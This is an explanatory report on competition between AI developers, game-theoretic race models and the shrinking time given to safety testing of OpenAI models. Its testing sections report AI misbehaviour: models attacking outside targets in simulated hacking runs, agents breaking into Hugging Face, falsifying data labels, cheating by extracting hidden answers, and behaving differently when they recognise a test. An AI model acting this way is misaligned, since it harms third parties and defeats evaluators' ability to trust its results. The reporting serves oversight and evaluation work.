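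OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited outside researchers to apply by 10 January 2025 for early use of the company's next frontier models, so that they could design new tests and demonstrate dangerous abilities. People who join such a programme are looking for faults, while a customer who gets early access mostly wants to finish a job and may report only the faults that get in the way.

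Some of the harm from waiting falls on defenders who were not chosen. By early June about 200 organisations had access to Mythos or were about to get it, but Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need tools of that kind, so it had reached at most about one in a thousand of them. Choosing the organisations whose failure would hurt the most people is sensible, but it favours large companies. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which both sell security services, were launch partners in Glasswing, and OpenAI later let both build its models into their products. Smaller security firms had to compete with them using weaker tools.

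Broad safeguards also keep a new model from some paying customers. A biologist who bought Fable 5 in June got Opus 4.8's answers to most biology questions, even though the average rate of interruptions across all users was low. Subscribers whose plans gained and lost Fable at short notice could not easily rely on it for a long project.

Defenders' advantage from early access also fades as other developers catch up. On 2 June, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. Willison (2026) judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly in that class by 12 July. It came with guardrails, so its release did not give attackers the same abilities, but defenders cannot count on every later developer to add guardrails.

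Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI would go further and never release the strongest models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported a debate at both companies about reserving future frontier models for internal use and perhaps giving outsiders only products built on them. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Mills noted that unreleased models had already caused some of the industry's most serious incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

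## How a rival's launch moves a release date

When a rival launches a better model, a developer can respond by releasing its own sooner, for example by testing it for less time. Game theory helps explain when a profit-seeking developer would do so. Real cases are harder to interpret. In the best-documented one, OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.2 reportedly moved by less than three weeks, and the company denied that a competitor had set the date. Employees who reportedly objected wanted time to improve the model.

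### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first, so precautions slow a team down.

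The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster. Suppose one team has a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.9, for a score of 0.3. A rival with a capability of only 1.0 that cuts its safety level to 0.5 scores 0.5 and wins. The chance of disaster is then 50%, compared with 10% if the more capable team had won.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

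Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The calculation is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the reduction divided by µ, and taking a win from a rival is worth s × e. But the team also adds a little risk of disaster to the races it would have won anyway, which are 1/n of all races among n teams. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(e × n), or at total safety if that figure is above 1.

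More teams make each one less careful, because the extra risk matters to a team only if it wins, and it now wins less often. Greater enmity between teams also makes them less careful, because it makes losing worse. The race is safer when skill counts for more (a higher µ), because a team then gains less by skimping on precautions.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap between the best two matters. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s minus the gap, which is also roughly what winning would then be worth to it. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e), where e is the level of enmity between teams. The runner-up gives up only if letting the leader win is worth at least as much to it as winning, so the leader's safety level can be no higher than the gap divided by e. At maximum enmity (e = 1), a leader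 that is 0.3 ahead can stay in front only with a safety level of 0.3 or less, so the chance of disaster is at least 70%.

The table applies the paper's formulas to a race in which µ is 2.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
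| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every case, because a team that doesn't know it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has less reason to take risks. The other two patterns have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, having more teams can lower the danger. At µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak. Full knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge when enmity and µ are both low. With two teams, µ = 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 42% when both teams know everything and 56% when each knows only its own capability.

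AI developers publish benchmark scores with every launch, so they know a good deal about each other's capabilities. When a rival launches, a developer can see how large the gap between them has become, and in this model a small gap makes the leader reckless. But the model describes a single race with one winner, whereas commercial developers launch again within months and the one that comes second still has customers.

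### An example with two developers

A smaller example, with invented figures, fits a commercial launch better. Two developers have each finished a model and must choose between a short test and a long one. If they launch together, each earns $10 billion. If only one chooses the short test, it launches first and earns $13 billion, the other earns $5 billion, and cheaper competitors earn the remaining $2 billion. A model has a 15% chance of a serious public failure after a short test and 5% after a long one. A failure costs its developer $10 billion, so the expected cost is $1.5 billion after a short test and $0.5 billion after a long one.

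If the rival chooses the long test, a developer can expect $11.5 billion from a short test and $9.5 billion from a long one. If the rival chooses the short test, the figures are $8.5 billion and $4.5 billion. The short test pays better whatever the rival does, so both developers choose it. In this prisoner's dilemma, each ends up with $8.5 billion, although each would have had $9.5 billion if both had chosen the long test.

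Now suppose courts or angry customers make a failure more expensive, and nothing else changes. The table shows one developer's expected earnings in billions of dollars.

| Cost of a failure | Both test long | Short test, rival long | Long test, rival short | Both test short | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10bn | 9.5 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 8.5 | Both short |
| $40bn | 8 | 7 | 3 | 4 | Both long or both short |
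| $60bn | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Both long |

The short test adds 10 percentage points to the risk of failure, so on average it costs the developer a tenth of what a failure would cost. Going first is worth an extra $3 billion, which justifies the short test only if a failure would cost less than $30 billion. Being late has a larger effect because it loses the developer $5 billion. A developer that expects its rival to choose the short test will therefore choose it too, up to a failure cost of $50 billion.

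Between those two figures, the outcome depends on whether each developer trusts the other to run the long test. At $40 billion, a developer does better with the long test only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to choose it too. An unexpectedly early launch could lower that estimate below 50%, even if the rival had tested its model properly and simply started sooner.

How much the longer test reduces the chance of failure matters as much as the penalty for failing. If the extra weeks cut that chance only from 15% to 12%, releasing first would remain tempting unless a failure cost more than $100 billion. Developers that doubt their tests find much have a weak commercial reason to extend them.

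### When markets reward safety

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, argue that a market rewards safety if a company knows how safe its product is, customers can find out too, and those customers will pay less for a dangerous product or refuse to buy it. Liability law and regulation can partly compensate where the market does not reward safety.

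AI companies don't meet these conditions well. A person choosing a $20 subscription can compare answers and usage limits but has no practical way to judge how well the developer tested for rare faults. The developer may also misjudge its own model, since nobody fully understands how these systems reach their outputs. Customers learn something when a released model fails, but that is too late if the damage is irreversible.

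Much of the harm may also fall on people who never bought the product. Askell and colleagues compare this to a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles with a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians as well as drivers. Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. In the two-developer example, removing the temptation to release first takes a $30 billion penalty. A company that would go bankrupt after losing $25 billion never faces that full penalty, however much damage its model does.

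Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulators, courts and customers have made safety failures expensive for them. If so, companies can compete and still test for a long time, provided that outside rules raise the minimum standard for all of them at once.

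The argument also assumes that launching first brings an advantage, which Askell and colleagues acknowledge may not be true. A later entrant can learn from the first developer's mistakes and copy what works. If launching second didn't reduce revenue, each developer in the example would earn $10 billion whatever its timing, and the long test would be the better choice even if a failure cost only $10 billion. Developers that fear losing business customers permanently have more reason to hurry than those whose customers switch with each new model.

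The public can benefit when companies get caught in a contest they would rather avoid. A price war is also a prisoner's dilemma for the sellers, but customers gain from it, as subscribers did from the price cuts of summer 2026. A race to shorten testing, however, shifts risk onto customers and other people.

Askell and colleagues note that modeling competition as a one-off game is too pessimistic. Companies that compete repeatedly can reward a careful rival and retaliate against a careless one, and frequent launches give them many chances to do so. But each company has to know what the other did. Launch dates are public, while how long a rival spent on each test often isn't, so a developer may punish a competitor that was faster but not careless.

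### Newer models of the race

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their development speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. The firms risk disaster when the most capable AI is above a threshold, which safety research gradually raises. If that risk is low, the firms care enough about near-term profit, and both start at the threshold, the only equilibrium is to race forever. At intermediate risk, the firms may either race or pace themselves, pausing when they are slightly above the threshold until safety research catches up.

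Faster safety research, greater danger and more patience all make pacing easier to sustain. But the racing equilibrium remains even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI. A developer with excellent testers could therefore still race because it expects its rival to.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews work of this kind, including a two-firm model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. The 2013 result that ignorance is safest differs because teams in that model choose only once, so they can use knowledge only to decide when to gamble. Firms that choose repeatedly can also use it to check that a rival is still holding back. The review also cites Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts those resources towards speed,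 in line with the older finding about the number of teams.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives exact thresholds for one two-player race. Before any setback, two safe players average 59 points each and two unsafe players average 68. If only one plays safe, it gets 5.4 points and its unsafe rival gets 121.6. An unsafe player loses everything if a setback occurs. Among players who commit to one strategy throughout, unsafe play is the only equilibrium when the maximum risk of a setback is below 51.5%. Between 51.5% and 92.1%, it is stable for both to play safe or for both to play unsafe. Above 92.1%, only safe play is stable.

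Under these payoffs, when the risk is between about 13% and 92.1%, two unsafe players average less than the 59 points they would get by both playing safe, yet neither gains by switching alone. Below 51.5%, even an agreement to play safe would not hold, because each player would do better by breaking it. The payoffs are extreme, since a lone safe player gets less than a tenth of what it would with a safe partner. A developer that launches a few weeks late loses far less than that, so real developers should need a smaller threat to make them careful.

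*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why fear of a catastrophe may not lead developers to delay a release without pressure from courts. Standard investment theory advises companies to delay an irreversible project whose outcome is very uncertain. But if an AI catastrophe would hurt every developer, whoever caused it, the loss appears on both sides of each developer's calculation and cancels out.

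Suppose the next generation of models carries a 10% chance of a disaster that would cost each developer $100 billion. A developer then expects to lose $10 billion whether it or its rival launches first, so its choice depends on the profit from launching early. This holds only if the rival's model would be just as dangerous. If longer testing would lower the overall chance of disaster, the developer has something to gain from it, even when a disaster would hurt both companies.

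### ChatGPT and DeepSeek R1

These models mostly assume that a company gains speed by giving up safety. A real developer can also speed up by taking staff off other projects, leaving out a feature or renting more chips, so an earlier launch does not by itself mean a shorter safety test. Even measuring how far the launch date moved requires knowing what date the company had planned before its rival launched.

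Google's reaction to ChatGPT is the earliest well-known case. OpenAI released the chatbot at the end of November 2022. Google's management declared a "code red", and Fortune (2025) wrote that Google's teams probably spent their holidays racing to respond. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, the following February. This sequence makes it very likely that ChatGPT hurried Google, but without an earlier planned date for Bard, nobody can say by how much.

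DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through problems step by step, on 20 January 2025. R1 impressed users and had reportedly cost far less to train than OpenAI's o1. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the new competitor invigorating and wrote "We will pull up some releases", according to the technology site BGR. OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on 31 January. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025) cited a report by Wired that OpenAI had brought the date forward because of R1.

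The public timetable hardly moved, though. BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?* noted that OpenAI had said in December that the model could be out by the end of January. On 17 January, three days before R1 appeared, Altman said it would arrive in about a couple of weeks, and it arrived exactly two weeks later. OpenAI may have fallen behind internally and then caught up, which would reconcile Wired's report with the public dates. Also on 17 January, Altman said OpenAI had finalised a version of o3-mini and thanked outside researchers for their safety testing. At least some of the outside testing was therefore complete before DeepSeek could have affected it.

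Wired's sources made a more worrying claim about o1, which OpenAI had introduced the previous September. They said the company had given up some "experimental rigor" for speed and had deployed the model on software it had not designed for commercial use. That would be evidence that OpenAI was rushing before R1 existed. But the claim is about how OpenAI built and ran the model, not how long it tested the model for dangerous abilities.

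### GPT-5.2 and OpenAI's code red

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and it topped several leaderboards. At the start of December, Altman declared a code red and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. Tom Warren of The Verge, citing insiders, then reported in an article reposted by Techyes that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.2 later in December but had brought the launch forward to 9 December because of pressure from competitors. TechRadar's *OpenAI races Gemini 3 to the top with GPT‑5.2 drop this week* gave a similar account.

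OpenAI launched the model on 11 December. If it had originally planned a December launch, the date moved by at most 20 days. Warren's information came from unnamed sources, and OpenAI did not answer his questions before he published.

On launch day, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). The company had worked on the model for many months, and selected business customers had been trying it for several weeks. Kahn points out that OpenAI must therefore have finished the model before Altman declared the code red.

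Simo's answer shows that OpenAI did not build GPT-5.2 in response to Gemini 3, but it is weaker evidence about whether Gemini 3 shortened the last few weeks of testing. A company can finish a model in November, plan to test it until late December and then stop testing in early December. Customers with early access, including Zoom and Shopify, spent several weeks testing how well the model worked, which does not show how long anyone tested its safety. Simo said that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety protocols, but she gave no dates for the safety tests.

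Some employees reportedly asked for a later launch so they could have more time to improve the model (Bellan, 2025, *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*). This supports the claim that managers chose speed over the wishes of some staff, but the reported disagreement was about quality. Under the code red, OpenAI also delayed several other projects and moved people and computing power to ChatGPT, which could make an earlier date possible without cutting any tests.

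Warren had noted that OpenAI's planned dates often shift because of development problems and server capacity as well as rivals, so it is risky to attribute every change to a competitor. But in this case several accounts connect the date to Gemini 3, and OpenAI had an obvious motive. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-5.2 matched or beat human experts on 70.9% of a set of professional tasks, compared with 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google could keep advertising the better model until GPT-5.2 came out. The evidence suggests that competition brought the launch forward, but does not show whether OpenAI did less safety testing as a result.

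### A launch that OpenAI postponed

OpenAI's 2025 open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, followed the opposite pattern. DeepSeek had released R1 as an open-weight model, and on 1 February, Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reported that Altman thought his company needed a new open-source strategy. Competition thus helped lead OpenAI to consider releasing an open-weight model.

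On 11 July 2025, days before the planned launch, Altman postponed the release of the OpenAI model later named gpt-oss. He said OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and that it did not know how long they would take. He added that the company could not take the model back once people had downloaded it. OpenAI released it on 5 August, about three weeks late.

That is about as long as the largest possible shift for GPT-5.2, but in the opposite direction. OpenAI accepted a three-week delay even though rivals were already offering free models. But its incentives were unusual. If testers miss a fault in ChatGPT, the company can add a filter or withdraw the model within hours. It can't do this with an open-weight model, so a missed fault can do more harm. A delay also doesn't postpone any subscription revenue from customers who run the model themselves. The postponement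 fits the two-developer example, in which a larger loss from failure makes the long test worthwhile. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a flagship that subscribers are waiting to use.

### Anthropic's response to GPT-6 Astra

The clearest report in 2026 of a rival affecting launch plans involved Anthropic. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and said it surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). Sixteen days later, The Straits Times carried a Reuters report in which three unnamed sources said Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum before selling shares to the public (*Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*, 2026).

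Anthropic was under commercial pressure. Astra had about 13% of the corporate AI spending tracked by the expense company Ramp, compared with about 8% for Claude Fable. On OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to different models, customers had just spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in over two and a half years. Some potential investors were reconsidering whether Anthropic still led the business market, though others thought its lead was large enough to survive.

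On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. A week later, his company, Anthropic, was reportedly discussing whether to respond to a competitor with a launch. The two positions are compatible if Amodei thinks a slowdown works only when everyone joins in, as the two-developer example predicts when trust is low, but they are still hard to explain to customers who chose Anthropic for its caution.

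The report does not establish that Anthropic moved a date. It mentions no earlier release plan, and The Straits Times noted that Anthropic declined to comment. One source said the company was evaluating the new model's safety as part of the decision, so Anthropic had not decided to launch regardless of the results. Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, just over seven weeks after the report, so if that was the model under discussion, Anthropic did not release it within days.

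Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI was pausing some parts of its work on Astra because of concerns about the model's hacking abilities. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, and one person familiar with the matter told Axios that the incident had changed how AI companies thought about building more powerful systems. OpenAI began releasing Astra 24 days after the report, so the pause cannot have delayed the launch for long after it became public. Even so, OpenAI accepted some delay while Anthropic had Fable on sale.

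The government can also change how much business a developer loses to rivals by waiting. The Information reported that in June 2026 Altman told employees OpenAI would at first show GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the federal government's request. Officials would approve customers one by one. OpenAI planned the public launch for 9 July, according to *OpenAI launching most advanced GPT model after delaying release* (2026). During the first part of that delay, a government order kept Anthropic's Fable off the market, so OpenAI was not losing customers to its closest rival's best model.

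### How often developers release flagships

If competition were speeding up launches across the industry, the intervals between them should have shrunk. Whether they have depends on what counts as a new flagship. The table includes only new whole-number generations and shows the time from the first release of one to the first release of the next.

| Developer | Generations | Days between them |
|---|---|---|
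| OpenAI | GPT-4, GPT-5, GPT-6 | 877, 392 |
| Anthropic | Claude 1, 2, 3, 4, Fable 5 | 119, 237, 444, 383 |
| Google | Gemini 1, 2, 3, 4 | 371, 342, under 365 |

By this measure, OpenAI has sped up a great deal, Google has stayed at roughly one generation a year, and Anthropic took longer on its recent generations than on its first ones. The measure counts the two and a half years between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as a single gap, although OpenAI released GPT-4o and o1 during that time.

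Smaller upgrades follow a different pattern. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.1 97 days later, on 12 November, according to 9to5Mac. GPT-5.2 followed after only 29 days, an unusually short gap. GPT-5.6 reached the public 210 days after that. If OpenAI released every number in between, it averaged one upgrade about every 53 days. GPT-6 Astra then came 56 days after GPT-5.6, and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after that. OpenAI's upgrades now arrive roughly every two months, but the pace has not increased steadily.

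Launches can be close together even when testing is long, because a developer can test several models at once. If each test takes 12 weeks and three models are in testing at any time, the developer can launch one every four weeks. Testing of GPT-5.2 probably overlapped with testing of its predecessor, GPT-5.1, because early customers had used GPT-5.2 for several weeks by 11 December, when GPT-5.1 had been out for only a little over four weeks.

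When test periods overlap, each model gets less testing unless the company hires more testers. If twelve people test three models at once instead of one at a time, each model gets four people and a third as much work in its 12 weeks. The developer could still truthfully say that its tests last as long as before.

Frequent launches also make any delay look worse, because it takes up a larger share of a model's time as its developer's best. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's best model for 75 days. Holding it back for three more weeks without postponing its successor would have cut that time by 28%. For a model that remains its developer's best for a year, the same delay would cut it by less than 6%.

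## How much time safety testing gets

OpenAI's testers had up to six months with GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. In 2026, one outside team had three days with GPT-6 Astra. The figures aren't directly comparable because the six months covered a whole programme of tests, while the three days were for one team's part of the testing. But OpenAI now tests its finished models for less time than it tested GPT-4. Insiders have repeatedly described pressure to meet launch dates, though the evidence that competition determined those dates is less direct.

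### What testers do

Developers test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. Many of these tests run without human help. One that OpenAI used on GPT-6 Astra contains 869 known software flaws, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). For each flaw, the model gets a description and the affected program, and must write an attack that works on a separate machine. An AI judge then checks that the attack used that flaw and not a shortcut.

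Harder tests take longer because the model needs more time to work. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser without hints. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public version. OpenAI could run other tests at the same time, but Astra needed a working attack before it could start adapting it.

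Tests also become less useful over time. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark that tests whether a model can write attacks using known flaws, and OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training. The company then built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Developers save less time by reusing tests if they have to keep replacing them.

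Tests with people are usually slower. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI asked experts to try their own biological scenarios on a version of each model that refused nothing. The experts scored how much the model would help someone with their expertise and how much it would help a novice, though the novice score is a guess. To measure the help to novices directly, a developer would have to recruit novices, give the model to only some of them, and wait while both groups attempted the task.

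Developers can do some of this work before a model exists. OpenAI held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists to identify which steps in building a weapon might become easier with future models. The results can shape tests for several later models.

Red-teamers from four private firms tried to break Astra's safeguards. They were told which layer had blocked each attempt, but no firm found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. Testers must also check that safeguards do not block harmless requests. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it allowed only 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%.

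Other tests check how a model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. AISI designed the test after other models attacked real open-source projects, so it could not have prepared the test long in advance.

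If testers find a fault, the developer has to repair it and somebody has to test the repair. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives dates for one such case. SecureBio got access to the model on 26 October and sent OpenAI its first findings four days later. With the separate biology filters switched off, the model refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, while earlier test versions of OpenAI's models had refused all of them.

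OpenAI sent updated configurations on 6 November, and a repaired version refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. The filters had blocked all these requests in every version with full safeguards, so the fault was in a second line of defence. It still mattered, because the model itself would have done little to stop an attacker who got past the filters. A team with only three days might have found the fault but could not have tested a repair that arrived a week later.

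### What automation can shorten

One part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in Astra took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). One chip would need almost 23 years to do that work, but 10,000 chips could finish it in 20 hours. Calendar days are therefore a very poor measure of how much of this kind of testing a developer has done.

Automation helps most with rare faults. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that studies deception by AI models, ran Astra through a simulated research task 10,000 times, and Astra falsified data labels in 17 of those runs. With only 100 runs, Apollo would have had about a 16% chance of seeing this at least once. Apollo completed the 10,000 runs, and another 20,000 for comparison, within a three-day testing period.

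Apollo still did not treat Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way, partly because of the "limited evaluation window" and partly because Astra might have recognised the tests. At the highest effort setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned in 50.6% of samples that it might be in a test, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Repeating the same test more often would not have helped much without designing a new one that Astra was less likely to recognise.

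METR (2026) ran into a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate of how long a task Sol could complete therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and counted the cheating. Software can flag suspicious runs, but people still have to decide what counts as cheating and how to score it.

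Automated tests can also contain mistakes that take time to find. On 22 September, 19 days after it began releasing Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a set of health questions because it had set up the original test incorrectly.

Automation shortens only the part of safety testing that machines can do. In an invented example, a developer needs 12 days for tests that machines can run and eight days for work that people must do before and after them, such as designing tests, interpreting results and fixing problems. If the machine tests become ten times faster, the total falls from 20 days to 9.2. If they become a hundred times faster, it falls to about 8.1. After that, the developer can finish much sooner only by adding people, doing more steps at once or leaving something out.

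### A week for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush a new testing protocol to meet the launch date set by OpenAI's leaders, according to three people familiar with the matter. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. Testers compressed the work into a single week despite complaints from staff. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said.

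A representative of the team responsible for the tests gave a more favourable account, saying that a week had been enough to complete them, though the timing had been "squeezed". The team had rehearsed in the weeks before so that it could start as soon as it had the model. It had also scheduled human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

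Rehearsals save calendar time without weakening a test, but they do not give anyone longer to think about the results. The team had warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to review them. The representative recalled that the team concluded, "Let's not do it again". A company spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners but said it would allow more time in future.

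### Days for o3

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to test its latest models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The main example was o3, a reasoning model released five days after the story appeared. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that testers sometimes had less than a week.

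Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* reports that testers found dangerous abilities in GPT-4 only after two months of work. How strongly this counts against testing a model for only days depends on why the discovery took so long. If GPT-4's testers had to invent their methods, later testers with ready-made tests might find the same abilities in days. If the discovery came from many people trying unusual approaches over many weeks, a short test would probably miss such abilities.

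The Financial Times's sources also objected to gaps in OpenAI's testing. The company had committed to tests for misuse, which can involve fine-tuning a model (training it further) on a dangerous subject to see how capable it could become. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. A former employee criticised the company for testing checkpoints instead of the finished model.

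OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It said that there was no agreed standard for fine-tuning and that it followed best practice. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, thought OpenAI had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI rated o3 below the "High" risk level in all three categories it tracked.

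Later that year, OpenAI did run the slower kind of test on its open-weight model, gpt-oss, fine-tuning it adversarially to see how dangerous someone else could make it. The company spent several weeks sharing its method and results with outside reviewers, and changed the procedure on their advice. This shows that it could make time for fine-tuning, at least for a model it could not withdraw after release.

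METR also thought it had too little time with o3. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test…* reports that METR tested the model "in a relatively short time" and with only simple supporting software, so it expected more effort to produce higher scores. Underestimating a model's abilities is more dangerous than overestimating them, because developers choose safeguards to match the abilities that testers find. Less than two months earlier, METR had received only an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, a week before the model's release.

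### Documented testing times

The table covers only OpenAI's models, so it can't show whether Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.2, or Google tested Gemini 4, for more or less time.

| Model and release | Tester | Days | Version tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | OpenAI's testers | Up to about 180 | Early checkpoints for outside evaluators | Windows Central, OpenAI |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI's preparedness team | 7 | New model, with an earlier version in reserve | Sun Journal |
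| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7, from access to release | Earlier checkpoint | METR |
| o3, April 2025 | Staff and outside groups | "Just days", sometimes under 7 | Checkpoints that OpenAI called near-final | City AM |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | "A relatively short time" | — | TechCrunch |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 | Near-final | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | 18, from access to final report | Several configurations, with launch candidates for the last 7 days | SecureBio |

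The figures for outside teams show no steady decline. SecureBio had 18 days in November 2026, while METR had a week with GPT-4.5. But the two do different work, and a biology test may need longer.

The dates of GPT-6 Astra allow a firmer comparison of OpenAI's testing as a whole. The model's knowledge cutoff was 30 April 2026 and its first release was on 3 September, so OpenAI had at most 18 weeks to test the finished version, compared with about 26 for GPT-4. The real figure must be lower because OpenAI also had to finish training Astra in that time. But OpenAI used GPT-4's 26 weeks to improve the model as well as test it, so not all of the difference is lost testing time.

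The number of days spent testing is also a poor measure of effort. Anthropic's outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5. At 40 hours a week, 1,000 hours would take one person 25 weeks or 25 people one week. The person working alone would have months rather than a week to learn from failed attempts.

### What outside evaluators can see and publish

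Some evaluators now have much more access to models than they did in early 2025. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had the final checkpoint, a second version without the usual safeguards, and the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI also answered questions about key claims about risk. An evaluator who can read the reasoning may learn more in a week than one who sees only the answers.

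Access still varies between organisations. Apollo could read Astra's reasoning for two of its three days, but it had not been able to read GPT-5.6 Sol's. It therefore had to compare Astra's awareness of tests with that of an older model, GPT-5.5.

METR published its summary on 26 June 2026, after OpenAI's communications and legal teams had approved it. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public 13 days later, so customers could read about the cheating before they could use the model.

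OpenAI's sample contract terms may help explain why testing times are hard to find. They make the terms of the agreement confidential, which could include how long an evaluator has to test a model. One of the samples ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then OpenAI would probably have replaced the model several times.

OpenAI began releasing Astra before AISI, one of its outside evaluators, had finished interpreting a worrying result. The model had attacked simulated outside targets, but AISI did not know whether it did so only when it had correctly worked out that they weren't real. If so, the result would be much weaker evidence that the model might attack real targets. AISI was still running experiments on this when OpenAI published the system card.

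AISI's separate report on hacking, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), came out on 1 December, two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's launch and almost three months after GPT-6 Astra's. AISI had tested the models with their cyber safeguards off on a simulated company network that contained no deliberately planted way in. It may have run the tests and told OpenAI the results much earlier, but customers could not take the report into account at launch.

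In October 2026, three fired OpenAI employees alleged that the company had punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outsiders, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs may tell evaluators less, so evaluators would learn less in the same number of days.

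### Late and missing system cards

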